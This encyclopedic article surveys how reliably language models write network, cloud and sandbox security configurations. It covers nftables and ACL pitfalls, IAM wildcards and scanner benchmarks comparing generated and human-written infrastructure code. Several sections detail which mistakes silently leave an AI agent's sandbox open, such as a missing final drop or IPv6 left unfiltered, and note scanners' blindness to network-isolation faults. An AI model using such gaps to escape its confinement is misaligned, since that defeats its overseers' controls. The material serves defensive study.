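# Reliability of language models at writing network and sandbox security configurations

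## What these configurations do and how they fail

A security configuration is a file or setting that determines which connections, actions or files a computer system allows. Firewalls, cloud accounts and web servers depend on these configurations, as do sandboxes, which limit what the programs or AI systems running inside them can reach. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write many of these configurations, sometimes when a person asks and sometimes as one step of a longer task that an AI agent carries out alone. A mistake can remove the barrier a configuration is meant to create. In evaluation incidents that Anthropic began disclosing in July 2026, for example, a misconfiguration gave Claude models under test a live internet connection.

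Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined confinement as letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release them. Two of its design principles still govern the field. Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs. Default deny, which the paper called "fail-safe defaults", means blocking everything not expressly allowed. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that denial may no longer be a sufficient rule for cars and planes, where refusing a command can be dangerous. This objection has little force for a sandbox, because a blocked connection only disrupts some work, while an open one defeats the purpose of confinement.

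### Firewall rules and access-control lists

Data cross a network in packets. Each packet carries a source address, a destination address, a protocol (often TCP, which sets up a two-way connection) and two port numbers. The destination port identifies the service on the receiving machine that the packet is for; port 443, for instance, is for encrypted web traffic. A firewall rule is a line that allows or blocks packets based on these values. The five values are enough to express the logic of most firewall rules, as *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025) points out.

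An access-control list puts such lines in order on a network device. On a router from the equipment maker Cisco, one line might read:

```
access-list 120 permit tcp host 192.0.2.10 host 198.51.100.20 eq 443
```

It lets the machine at 192.0.2.10 open an encrypted web connection to the machine at 198.51.100.20; `eq 443` means that the destination port must be 443. The router checks each packet against the lines from top to bottom and stops at the first match, which is why Cisco calls the order of the lines critical. If nothing matches, the router rejects the packet, because every list ends with an unwritten line that denies everything. A list with only a deny line therefore blocks all traffic. Even a correct list has no effect until an administrator attaches it to one of the router's interfaces.

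Shortening a list can change what it permits. Cisco gives the example of four neighbouring networks, 192.168.146.0 to 192.168.149.0. A correct list needs two lines, because the smallest single address block that covers all four also permits four others, those with 144, 145, 150 and 151 as the third number.

### One sandbox and three mistakes

Take a sandbox for an AI coding agent whose only permitted outside connection goes to one service, at the address 203.0.113.10 on port 443. Real setups look much like this. *init-firewall.sh*, a script that a programmer adapted from one by Anthropic, blocks all outbound traffic from a coding agent's container except to a short list of services the work requires. In nftables, a packet filter built into Linux, the rules for the one-service sandbox could be:

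```
table inet sandbox {
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority 0; policy accept;
    ip daddr 203.0.113.10 tcp dport 443 accept
    drop
  }
}
```

A chain is an ordered list of rules, and `hook output` attaches this one to the traffic that programs in the sandbox send. The `accept` rule lets packets through to the one address and port. Everything else falls to the next line, `drop`, which discards it. The phrase `policy accept` decides the fate of any packet that reaches the end of the chain unmatched; here none does, because `drop` catches them all. (A file for real use would normally add a line for traffic that stays inside the machine.)

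If the writer puts `drop` first, no packet reaches the `accept` rule, because a drop takes effect immediately and ends the evaluation (nftables wiki, *Configuring chains*). The agent's first request to its service therefore fails, and somebody looks for the reason.

If the order is right but the final `drop` is missing, packets for the service still match the `accept` rule. Packets for any other address match nothing, reach the end of the chain and leave under `policy accept`. The agent does its job without any error message, but it can reach the whole internet. Deleting `policy accept` does not help, because nftables accepts by default. The same omission would be safe on a Cisco router, where the implicit deny would block the remaining packets.

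Writing `policy drop` into the chain guards against this, because a forgotten line then blocks some traffic instead of allowing all of it. An industry security benchmark, reproduced in Tenable's *4.3.3 Ensure nftables default deny firewall policy*, requires this setting on the ground that acceptable uses are easier to list than unacceptable ones. It also warns that people changing firewall settings over the network may lock themselves out, which is hard to overlook.

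The last mistake is writing `table ip` instead of `table inet`. The internet uses both IPv4 addresses, such as 203.0.113.10, and newer IPv6 addresses, such as 2001:db8::10. An `ip` table handles only IPv4 packets, while an `inet` table handles both kinds, according to the nftables wiki's *Nftables families*. The final `drop` in an `ip` table therefore doesn't apply to IPv6 packets, so a machine with an IPv6 connection can reach every IPv6 destination. Even a fairly careful tester can miss this, because an attempt to reach a forbidden IPv4 address still fails as it should. `ip` is also the default when no family is named, according to Arch Linux's manual page *NFT(8)*, so both silent mistakes are the tool's defaults.

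Whether IPv4-only rules allow too much or too little depends on the firewall's defaults. Amazon Web Services (AWS) protects individual cloud machines with firewalls called security groups, which block inbound traffic unless a rule allows it. According to AWS's *IPv6 security and monitoring considerations*, a rule that opens a web server to all IPv4 visitors therefore still blocks IPv6 visitors, who will complain. For outbound traffic, AWS's *Default security groups for your VPCs* lists one rule that allows all IPv4 traffic and, on networks with IPv6 addresses, a separate rule that allows all IPv6 traffic. On those networks, deleting only the IPv4 rule leaves all outbound IPv6 traffic allowed.

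### Cloud policies, containers and infrastructure code

A firewall sees addresses. If the one permitted address belongs to a cloud storage service with thousands of customers, the firewall cannot distinguish the agent's own files from anyone else's, and an IAM policy has to. IAM stands for identity and access management; an IAM policy is a cloud provider's document stating who may do what to which resource. This fragment lets its holder read files in one storage area:

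```
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::sandbox-data/*" }
```

The order of statements in an AWS access policy does not matter. AWS denies every request by default, except those from the account's root user. A policy must expressly allow a request, and an express deny anywhere overrides any allow (AWS, 2025). Forgetting to allow something is therefore fairly safe. The typical dangerous mistake is a wildcard that allows too much. With `s3:*` as the action, the agent can still read its files, but it can also overwrite and delete them. For most resources, a separate policy attached to the resource can also grant access that the user's own policy never mentions, so reading one policy is not always enough to tell what is allowed.

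The sandbox itself is often a container. The US standards body NIST, in a draft of its guidance (NIST's *Application Container Security Guide*), describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. Unlike a full virtual machine, a container has no operating-system core of its own. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the central program that opens files, starts processes and sends packets on behalf of every other program. Containers rely on the kernel's own isolation mechanisms to hold untrusted code, as *Towards Improving Container Security* explains, so their safety depends on a handful of settings:

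- The user account. A process that runs as root, the administrator account, has far more ways to damage the host if it gets out; `--user 1000` selects an ordinary account.
- Capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority. `--cap-drop=ALL` removes them. A container that keeps the network-administration capability may be able to delete the firewall rules that confine it.
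- System-call filters. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, and a filter such as Linux's Seccomp lists which requests may go through. A strict filter might kill the program for anything except writing to its standard output.

Infrastructure code sits above all of these. It consists of text files from which servers, networks and permissions come into being automatically, and Terraform is the most widely used language and tool for it. Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code*, describe how Terraform turns such declarations into commands to the cloud provider. The one-service rule could look like this:

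```
egress {
  from_port   = 443
  to_port     = 443
  protocol    = "tcp"
  cidr_blocks = ["203.0.113.10/32"]
}
```

The suffix `/32` means one address. If the string were replaced with `0.0.0.0/0`, the rule would permit encrypted connections to every IPv4 address. The agent would work as before, and each new deployment from the file would repeat the error.

### Why over-permissive errors stay hidden

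A configuration is over-restrictive if it blocks a connection the owner intends to allow, and over-permissive if it allows one the owner does not intend. A single file can be both, for instance if it allows the wrong address instead of the intended one.

Ordinary use of a system tests almost nothing outside *I*. In the sandbox example, *I* has one member, which a single request tests. Outside *I* are some 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses with 65,536 ports each, and all of IPv6. Ordinary testing therefore catches the less serious errors, which cause inconvenience by blocking intended access. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default deny because a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which people soon report, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes access tends to leave a way in that normal use never reveals.

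Official instructions can also omit a test of whether forbidden traffic is blocked. AWS's *Restricting a VPC's outbound traffic*, a guide to limiting what a private cloud network can reach, twice tells readers to confirm that their application still works after the change, but it includes no step for trying a forbidden destination. Some products for AI agents also allow most traffic by default. In early 2026, Docker, the container company, documented a default policy for its agent sandboxes that permitted all traffic except to a list of private and local addresses. That is a defensible choice for a coding assistant that frequently downloads packages, but an owner who wants a sandbox that can reach only one service has to change it.

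One session in a small experiment produced both kinds of error. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, asked seven developers with Seccomp experience to write a system-call filter for a 115-line monitoring program. One of them recorded the calls the program made and had ChatGPT turn the record into a filter. ChatGPT's first version allowed everything by default, which the developer spotted and corrected. The next version stopped the program after a few rounds because the recording had missed the call that renames a full log file. This error was obvious, and the developer fixed it after a hint from the researchers. The developer did not notice that the finished filter still let the program start new processes, which it did not need to do and which could help an attacker. Another participant, who wrote the rules by hand from a similar recording, left the same permission in,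 so the mistake is not unique to ChatGPT. Seven participants are too few to estimate an error rate, and the paper does not report one.

Three of the seven developers checked their work with what amounts to a negative test, which tries something forbidden and passes only if the system blocks it. One developer's test failed immediately because the developer had written the filter but forgotten to switch it on. The program had shown no sign of trouble, since it could run normally without the filter.

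### Four levels of correctness

Claims that a model writes "correct" configurations can mean very different things. A generated file can pass up to four checks:

| Level | What the check asks | Which faulty sandbox it catches | Studies that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It parses | Does the file obey the grammar of its language? | None | Syntax tests |
| It deploys | Does the system accept the file and build what it describes? | None | Deployment tests |
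| It passes a scanner | Does the file break any rule on a fixed list? | Perhaps the missing final `drop` | Scanner benchmarks; repair experiments that count remaining findings |
| It permits exactly what the owner intended | Are *C* and *I* the same set? | All three | Mathematical comparison of policies; network simulation and negative tests, for the cases they try |

Scanners such as Checkov, Trivy and KICS check configuration files against a list of security rules and report each violation as a finding. Verdet and colleagues ran Checkov on 812 open-source projects written before language models wrote many of these configurations. The projects followed access rules most often and rules on encrypting stored data least often. A total count of findings therefore combines violations of access rules with violations of rules on encryption and passwords.

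A scanner can be wrong about whether a file does what its owner intended. For example, one benchmark rule requires `policy drop`. A scanner that applies it literally fails the correct sandbox file above, because that file's policy is accept and its last line does the blocking. The scanner also passes an IPv4-only file with `policy drop`, even though IPv6 stays open. No general rule list can detect that 203.0.113.10 is the wrong address, because the list doesn't include what this owner wanted.

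Tools that combine several checks can also stop short of the last level. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli built a prototype that turns plain-English requests into firewall rules. It refuses any rule that allows traffic from anywhere to anywhere, then runs Batfish, a program that analyses network configurations without touching the network. Batfish can determine which machines can reach which others, but the prototype uses it only to check syntax and references and leaves reachability for future work. Refusing overly broad rules would not have caught the missing `drop` either, because the only rule left in that file is narrow. The prototype passed about 85% of its hand-written test cases, which required an exact match with a reference answer. This measures intention more closely than a scanner does, but it also fails differently worded rules that have the same effect, and the pass rate does not show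 whether the failures allowed too much or too little.

The level that a comparison between generated and human-written files tests depends on the standard it uses. Case reports document failures at the last level in systems that people were using, but they give no failure rate because they don't count the configurations that worked. Mathematical comparison is the most complete method, since it covers every possible request instead of a sample. It needs a precise statement of what the owner wanted, but outside a benchmark the owner's intent is often recorded only as a sentence in a prompt.

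## Scanner tests of generated infrastructure code

Many studies of generated infrastructure code measure its security with scanners, which can check thousands of files with little effort. Pass rates in these studies range from zero to above 90%. Part of that spread comes from differences in the models and the instructions they received, and much of the rest comes from how each study defines a pass.

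### How a scanner benchmark works

Researchers write tasks in plain English, such as creating a private storage area, and send each one to a model, which returns a file. A validator (for Terraform, usually the command `terraform validate`) checks that the file follows the language's grammar and uses settings that exist. Researchers usually exclude the files that fail and run the scanner on the rest.

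A scanner checks each resource that a file declares, such as a storage area, network or firewall, against the rules for its type. Checkov's rule CKV_AWS_145, for example, concerns encryption in S3, AWS's file storage service. If a file declares two storage areas and encrypts only one, the rule passes for the encrypted one and fails for the other (Agyekum and Santos, *Does Fixing Break Security?*, 2026). A study can therefore report the share of individual checks that passed, the number of findings per file or per resource, or the share of files without any findings.

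These measures can give very different impressions of the same files. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, built DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark of 153 tasks in CloudFormation, AWS's own language for infrastructure code. They deployed the generated files to a real AWS account and returned any error messages to the model for another attempt. On the first attempt the six models, which ranged from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7, produced a deployable file for 21% to 30% of the tasks. With up to 25 attempts and some advice from a human engineer, every model exceeded 90%. Checkov's results for the generated files were 75.3% of single checks passed, on average, but only 8.4% of files that passed every rule applying to them. (That figure leaves out files to which no rule applied. Counting those as passes raises it to 20.2%.)

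Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the gap between 75.3% and 8.4%. If a file is checked against nine independent rules and passes each with probability 0.753, it passes all nine with probability 0.753⁹, or about 8%. This is only an illustration, because real rules are not independent and files differ in length. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figure to critical failures in one or two rules per file, but their results do not separate serious failures from trivial ones.

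The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) presents the two headline results, deployability above 90% and security compliance below 10%, as a gap between what works and what is safe. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they received many rounds of feedback about deployment errors and none about security.

Several later studies take their tasks from IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark of 458 Terraform tasks. It tests whether a file builds what the prompt describes and does not measure security. Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* that GPT-4 solved 19% of the tasks on the first try. In their tests, GPT-5 scored 54.9 with relevant reference material in its prompt, and 74.0 when several specialised copies of the model divided the work and used outside tools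 to check it.

### Seven models and three levels of instruction

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested whether security improves when the prompt mentions it. In May 2026 they gave seven models 17 tasks from IaC-Eval. The tasks involve S3 storage, encryption keys and private cloud networks, and six language models had to agree unanimously that each was relevant to security. Every task came with one of three levels of instruction:

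- no mention of security;
- general guidelines, such as encrypting data and blocking public access;
- detailed instructions that named the scanners' own rules and the settings they require.

Half of the prompts at each level also contained an example of a compliant file. With five runs of every version, each model wrote 510 files.

A file passed Checkov if it broke none of the AWS rules. It passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium, high or critical severity. The table gives the number of passes at each level, in the order none, general, detailed. These counts cover only the tasks for which a model wrote at least one valid file at every level, which leaves out some valid files from the four small models. The last column gives the number of valid files on those tasks at the detailed level, so it is the denominator only for the detailed pass count.

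| Model | Valid files, all levels | Trivy passes | Checkov passes | Valid files counted, detailed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 2, 51, 24 | 0, 0, 2 | 146 |
| Claude Opus | 80.4% | 4, 105, 124 | 0, 4, 31 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 5, 78, 84 | 0, 0, 2 | 106 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 121 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48.8% | 0, 2, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 82 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 25.9% | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 14 |
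| Magicoder 7B | 21.2% | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 10 |

The paper calls the Claude model "Claude Opus 4", but it lists the endpoint claude-opus-4-5, so the model was probably Claude Opus 4.5.

Without security instructions, the three large commercial models wrote mostly valid Terraform, but only 11 of their files passed Trivy and none passed Checkov. WizardCoder, a small open model, produced valid files almost as often as Gemini, and none of its files passed Checkov either. Users can therefore infer very little about a file's security from its validity.

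With detailed instructions, 124 of Claude's 134 valid files (92.5%) passed Trivy, but only 31 passed Checkov. At this level of instruction, every file that passed Checkov also passed Trivy, whichever model wrote it. GPT-5.4 did best with general guidelines, which produced 51 Trivy passes. With detailed instructions, only 24 of its 146 files passed. Vargas and colleagues explain that the detailed prompts led it to add encrypted logs whose links to other resources Trivy failed to resolve. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the scanner's limits rather than weaker files. Twenty of the 24 passes came from three simple storage tasks.

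Pass rates that leave out invalid files overstate how well some models did. Each model received 170 requests at the detailed level. Of Gemini's 106 valid files, 84 (79%) passed Trivy, but only 49% of its requests produced a valid file with no serious findings. For Claude, 73% did. Some of the excluded files attempted ambitious security designs. GPT-5.4, for example, sometimes wrote an encryption key and a log that each depended on the other, which is sensible for security but which Terraform cannot build as written.

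Claude's 134 files are also repeated answers to only 17 tasks. On most tasks, every valid Claude file passed Trivy, but for a network with two subnets, only three of eight did. The paper's 95% confidence interval, 86.8% to 95.9%, treats the files as independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty about how Claude would do on new tasks.

### Which rules the files broke

In code generated from detailed instructions, the Checkov rule that failed most often, 583 times, requires a storage area to send a notification when its contents change. The next, with 534 failures, requires a copy of the data in a second geographical region. A rule on flow logs, which record the connections in a private network, failed 229 times. A file can break all three rules without exposing anything or letting anyone in.

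The rules in these benchmarks fall into groups with quite different consequences:

| Subject of the rule | Examples | What a violation can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Public storage, open ports, broad IAM permissions | Someone reaches or changes what the owner meant to protect |
| Record-keeping | Flow logs, event notifications | An intrusion goes unnoticed or is hard to reconstruct |
| Resilience | Copies in a second region | An outage or deletion destroys the only copy |
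| Encryption of stored data | Encrypted storage and logs | Data are readable if someone gets hold of them another way |

For a sandbox, only violations in the exposure group open a way out. Missing logs still matter, since logs may be the only evidence that a program got out. The network tasks on which Claude did worst involved both kinds of rule. The models tended to omit flow logs and restrictions on the network's default security group. Leaving that group unrestricted is an exposure violation because AWS's default group allows all outbound traffic.

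Severity labels are consistent with the list of common failures. Hase, Wang and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric (2026) gave all 458 IaC-Eval prompts to 11 models in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*. The models got up to five attempts to produce a valid file, with the validator's error messages as feedback. Checkov then found about five to fifteen violations per file, depending on the model and the difficulty of the task. For every model, 72% to 77% of the violations were in the two lowest of five severity classes, "info" and "low", and none was critical.

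This helps to explain why Claude did so much better on Trivy than on Checkov in the test by Vargas and colleagues. Their Trivy test ignored low-severity findings, while a single violation of any severity meant failing Checkov. The results would probably have been closer if the same filter had been applied to both scanners.

Newer models did not have fewer violations in the Mitsubishi Electric study. GPT-5.1-codex-mini, from November 2025, had 3,440, compared with 3,056 for GPT-4o-mini, from August 2024. But the newer models tended to declare more resources, which gave the scanner more to check. GPT-5.1-codex-mini had fewer high-severity violations than GPT-4o-mini, 253 compared with 348, but the improvement was not steady, since GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, had 343. Hase and colleagues had to exclude files that Checkov could not read, which may hide some violations by the weaker models.

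*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) tested newer Claude and Gemini models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in a benchmark of 100 tasks and 12 model configurations. The generated files had more scanner findings per resource than the human-written files used for comparison. None of these studies covers the strongest models of December 2026.

Shaw ran three scanners on the same 1,196 generated files. Checkov reported 14,017 findings, KICS 14,033 and Trivy 10,753. Sorted by subject, 4,554 findings concerned networking, 2,849 IAM, 2,149 logging and monitoring, and 2,140 encryption. The remaining 27,111, or 70%, fitted none of these categories, mostly because Checkov's rules do not map neatly onto them. Of the findings that did fit, 63% concerned networking or IAM, the two subjects closest to exposure. That share is hard to generalise because Shaw explicitly requested an insecure setting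 in many of the prompts.

### What security instructions achieve

The results of Vargas and colleagues suggest that a few general guidelines account for most of the improvement in security, at least for a capable model and a scanner that ignores minor findings. These guidelines raised Claude's Trivy passes from 4 to 105, and the detailed rules added only 19 more. Adding a compliant example to the prompt made almost no difference to security at any level. The detailed prompts named rules from the same lists that the scanners then applied, so the 92.5% shows how well Claude can follow a checklist and is weaker evidence of how it would handle a risk that nobody listed. An earlier benchmark by the same researchers, *Can Language Models Generate Secure Terraform Code?* (2026), covered six models and four S3 tasks. Compliance also rose with the detail of the prompt in that benchmark, and no model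 reached full compliance.

A longer checklist can also make a model perform worse. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on writing files for Ansible, a tool that installs and configures software on servers. Without security guidance, every model produced code with weaknesses. None used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords, and six failed to set file permissions.

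The researchers then expanded the prompt with rules from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security standards. There were 21 rules for the web server Tomcat and seven for the database MongoDB, each with the exact setting to use. One of them disables the network port through which Tomcat accepts a shutdown command.

Only four of the 16 models then produced code that the researchers counted as successful. The best, Claude Opus 4, satisfied 95.2% of the Tomcat rules and all of the MongoDB rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the four, although it satisfied only 38.1% of the Tomcat rules. The other 12 failed to follow so many instructions at once. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, returned incomplete code with syntax errors, although the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded. Each model wrote only one file per product in this test, so a failure may have been due to chance.

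The single word "secure" had much less effect in a study of two older models. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 89 tasks that invite an insecure answer. For example, a task might specify SHA1, an outdated algorithm, for protecting passwords without mentioning that it is unsafe. Only 7% of the resulting files were secure. GPT-4o produced insecure code without warning in 75% of cases and Gemini in 56%.

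When the prompt explicitly asked for secure code, GPT-4o's share of secure files rose to 17% and Gemini's to 8%, according to the abstract (the body of the paper gives a maximum of 19%). The share of insecure files without a warning fell further, to 44% for GPT-4o and 34% for Gemini. The remaining answers, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's and almost 60% of Gemini's, were insecure but came with a warning. Asking for secure code mainly made the models warn more often, while they still wrote what the task described. A warning helps a person who reads it, but an automated process that deploys the file may ignore it.

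The 7% applies to tasks that the researchers designed to provoke weaknesses, and ordinary requests could give a very different rate. Later papers sometimes omit this context. Agyekum and Santos, for example, give 7% as the share of generated scripts that are secure without explicit security guidance.

Further training can also help a model detect security weaknesses. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset of infrastructure code with answers that point out security weaknesses, and used it to train CodeLlama further. The tests covered nine kinds of weakness, including passwords written into the file and services open to every network address. Performance was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of weaknesses that receive a warning. CodeLlama's scores rose from about 0.3 to between 0.77 and 0.86. GPT-4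 scored between 0.55 and 0.59 without this training.

These scores measure recognition, so a model can score well by writing a weak file and reporting the weakness. Li and colleagues accept this because a model often cannot remove the problem alone, for example when only the user can supply a safely stored password. Their tests of models without the extra training also suggest that weaknesses are harder to recognize when writing a file than when inspecting one. For services open to every address, GPT-4 scored 0.94 when it inspected an existing file and 0.74 when it wrote one and reported the file's weaknesses. When the prompt requested only a script, the models rarely gave any warnings.

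### Faults, intentions and running systems

A file can pass a scan and still contain faults, even within the scanner's own field. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) tested ten scanners on files with known faults for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. KICS detected 54% of the 79 faults, Trivy 53% and Checkov 38%. Five of the faults concerned network policies, Kubernetes' rules on which containers may communicate. KICS, Trivy and Checkov found none of these five, and no other scanner found more than half of them. Five cases are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, and the results may not apply to AWS. Still, they give little reason to rely on these tools alone to check network isolation.

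*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that generated files can also let a program gain additional powers in ways that no existing rule describes. For example, a file might combine permissions that look harmless individually.

Scanners can also wrongly flag code that does what the owner wants when the rules forbid it. In Shaw's benchmark, 52 of the 100 prompts requested an insecure state, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote login. Following such a request produced a finding, so a model could have had a cleaner scan by ignoring it. Among the simpler tasks, these prompts accounted for 73% of all findings. An outside audit using different criteria counted 49 such prompts. Only 15 prompts described a function without prescribing any security state, and Shaw considers these too few to show what the models do by default.

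Custom rules can let a scan check part of what the owner intended. For 51 of the DPIaC-Eval tasks, a cloud engineer listed the resources and settings that a correct file must contain and wrote the required settings as custom Checkov rules. On average, 25.2% of the generated files met all of the requirements for their task. Zhang and colleagues' test comes much closer to measuring correctness than a standard scan does. But the lists covered only what had to be present, so a file with every required setting and one unwanted open port could still pass.

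Some security settings are not in the file that a scanner reads. Terraform files can leave values blank until deployment, and generated files often do. In the test by Vargas and colleagues, 346 of 413 failures at the planning stage, where Terraform works out what it would build, came from variables without a value. If the missing value is the range of addresses that a firewall admits, a scanner cannot evaluate the rule until somebody supplies the range. A scan of the file also cannot detect changes that an administrator makes after deployment.

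Checking the deployed system closes part of this gap. Konala and colleagues installed the generated software in isolated test environments and checked it with CIS-CAT Pro, the Center for Internet Security's assessment tool. This can reveal a setting that is correct in the file but never took effect. However, the tool compares settings with a fixed list, so it cannot replace a negative test.

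## Generated templates compared with human-written ones

Infrastructure code written by people also breaks scanner rules, so findings in generated files alone do not show whether a team would do worse with a model than with its own engineers. In August 2026, Shaw ran Checkov, Trivy and KICS on 1,196 generated files and 634 human-written templates. Among files of similar size, the generated ones had about 3.5 times as many findings per resource. The direction of this result is fairly reliable, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the benchmark counts resources and which human-written files it uses for comparison.

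### The benchmark

Sixty of the 100 tasks were simple and involved a single cloud service. The other 40 combined several parts, such as a network, a database, access permissions and monitoring. The study tested nine models in 12 configurations, with three reasoning settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and two for GPT-5. The other models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, two Gemini models and the open models Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3.

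Each model had one attempt per task and received no error messages. In the general instructions, it was assigned the role of a senior cloud engineer and asked for production-ready code, with no mention of security. Four answers to complex tasks exceeded the maximum output length, so there are 1,196 files instead of 1,200.

Shaw scanned all files, including invalid ones, whereas many studies scan only valid files. Only 27% to 35% of the files from the leading commercial models passed validation, so most of the files in the comparison could not have been deployed as written. Configurations with more valid files did not have clearly more or fewer findings per resource, but 12 configurations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

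### Why files must be matched by size

The benchmark scores each file by dividing the number of findings from all three scanners by the number of resources the file declares. A file with two resources and six findings scores 3. Without this division, a long file would look worse than a short one just because the scanners had more to check.

Dividing findings by the number of resources also distorts the comparison, because small files have far more findings per resource than large ones, whoever wrote them. Human-written files with one resource averaged 4.51 findings per resource, compared with 1.10 for those with 20 or more. One likely reason is that Terraform treats many protections as separate resources. A storage area declared alone can break rules on logging and public access. A longer file may add those protections, which removes findings and increases the number of resources that the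 remaining findings are divided by.

Suppose that a model has exactly twice the human rate at both sizes but writes mostly large files, while people write mostly small ones. The human rates below are rounded from the benchmark, and the other numbers are invented:

| Author | Small files | Large files | Average of all 100 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 files at 4.5 | 20 files at 1.1 | 3.8 |
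| Model | 20 files at 9.0 | 80 files at 2.2 | 3.6 |

The model does twice as badly at each size, yet its overall average is slightly better. The real data show a similar pattern. Human files declared 5.3 resources on average, while generated files for complex tasks declared about 50. On those tasks, the median file by Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.68 findings per resource, compared with a human median of 1.00. Shaw's dataset card, *GenIaC SecBench* (2026), therefore warns users to match files by resource count before comparing them.

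### The gap at each size

Matching produced these ratios between the generated and the human rate:

| Resources in the file | Generated rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 |

The last ratio is not statistically significant (p = 0.058). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The ratio rises between the fourth and fifth groups, although Shaw describes its decline with size as steady.

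The overall ratio for each configuration was between 3.21 and 3.87. That is higher than in every size group except the first, so single-resource files must account for much of the overall ratio. A team that asks a model for a complete cloud system will mostly get files in the largest group, where the benchmark does not establish a difference, possibly because it has too few large human-written files to detect one.

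Resource counts are also least reliable for single-resource files. The counting program found an average of 0.90 resources in the generated CloudFormation files, so it found none in some of them. It found about seven in human-written files in the formats that CloudFormation uses. If it counts a file with five storage areas as having one, the file joins the single-resource group with five times its true rate of findings per resource. The generated CloudFormation files had an apparent 18.7 findings per resource and the Kubernetes files 29.1, compared with 4.6 for Terraform. Shaw attributes the high figures to undercounting and warns against comparing formats, but the matched ratios combine all the formats.

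Kubernetes files may distort the result even where the count is right. One Kubernetes resource can describe a whole running program, including its user account, privileges and file access, so it can break many rules at once. The human-written files are mostly Terraform and CloudFormation, so the 120 generated Kubernetes files have few human-written counterparts, and matching by size does not correct for this.

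Comparing only the Terraform files gives a rough check. The generated files averaged 4.60 findings per resource and the human-written ones 2.75, a ratio of 1.7. The generated files were about ten times as long (23 resources compared with 2.3), and longer files normally have fewer findings per resource, so a comparison of files of similar length would probably show a ratio above 1.7. Shaw does not report such a comparison for Terraform alone.

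Shaw concluded from the similarity of the 12 ratios that choosing a different leading model would hardly change the result. Other analyses in the paper don't fit this conclusion well. In a regression that adjusts for the number of resources, the configurations' rates ranged from 0.73 to 4.64 times that of Claude Opus 4.6. Phi-3 had the highest rate but the fewest total findings, because it wrote almost no readable infrastructure.

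A rate per resource also doesn't show how many resources a model adds. Generated files declared 13 to 36 resources on average, depending on the configuration, so they had more findings in total than human-written files, as well as more per resource. The total can matter more for a sandbox, because a single open rule is enough to let a program escape.

### Findings are not weighted by harm

The comparison counts every finding equally, regardless of severity. Trivy and KICS labelled 18% of their findings in the generated files high or critical, and half low or informational. Checkov's findings have no severity labels because it provides them only with a commercial subscription. The paper does not compare generated and human-written files on serious findings alone, so the ratio for those could be higher or lower than 3.5.

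The sample findings in the *GenIaC SecBench* card come from one complex AWS file by Claude Opus 4.6. One is a missing time limit for cleaning up failed uploads. Others are network access-control lists that let any address reach the remote desktop port, which could expose a machine to attack. Checkov and KICS both flag the remote desktop problem, and KICS flags it many times, so one kind of mistake can add a dozen or so findings to the total. The scanners treated the human-written files the same way, but repeated findings would still affect the ratio if one group made that kind of mistake more often.

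### Reasoning before writing

Claude Opus 4.6 was tested in three settings to see whether writing out intermediate reasoning first makes its files more secure. In the standard setting, the model simply wrote the file. In the second, it was also instructed to think step by step. The third used Anthropic's extended thinking, a mode in which the model can reason at length before answering.

On the 60 simple tasks, files written with extended thinking had 13.2% fewer findings per resource than those written with the standard setting (p = 0.012) and 12.0% fewer than those written with the step-by-step instruction (p = 0.0013). The instruction alone reduced findings by only 1.3% compared with the standard setting. On complex tasks, extended thinking reduced findings by a similar 14.2%, but only about 30 pairs of files were available and the result was not significant. With high reasoning effort,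 GPT-5 had 10.2% fewer findings on simple tasks and 2.0% more on complex ones, but neither change was significant.

Even the significant results are fragile. When Shaw compared all pairs of configurations and corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between settings of the same model remained significant. In the regression, which covers both kinds of task, the rate was 27% lower with the step-by-step instruction than with the standard setting. That result was barely significant and conflicts with the paper's advice that such an instruction brings no measurable benefit. Anthropic also requires a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, when extended thinking is on, so the comparison changed both thinking and temperature.

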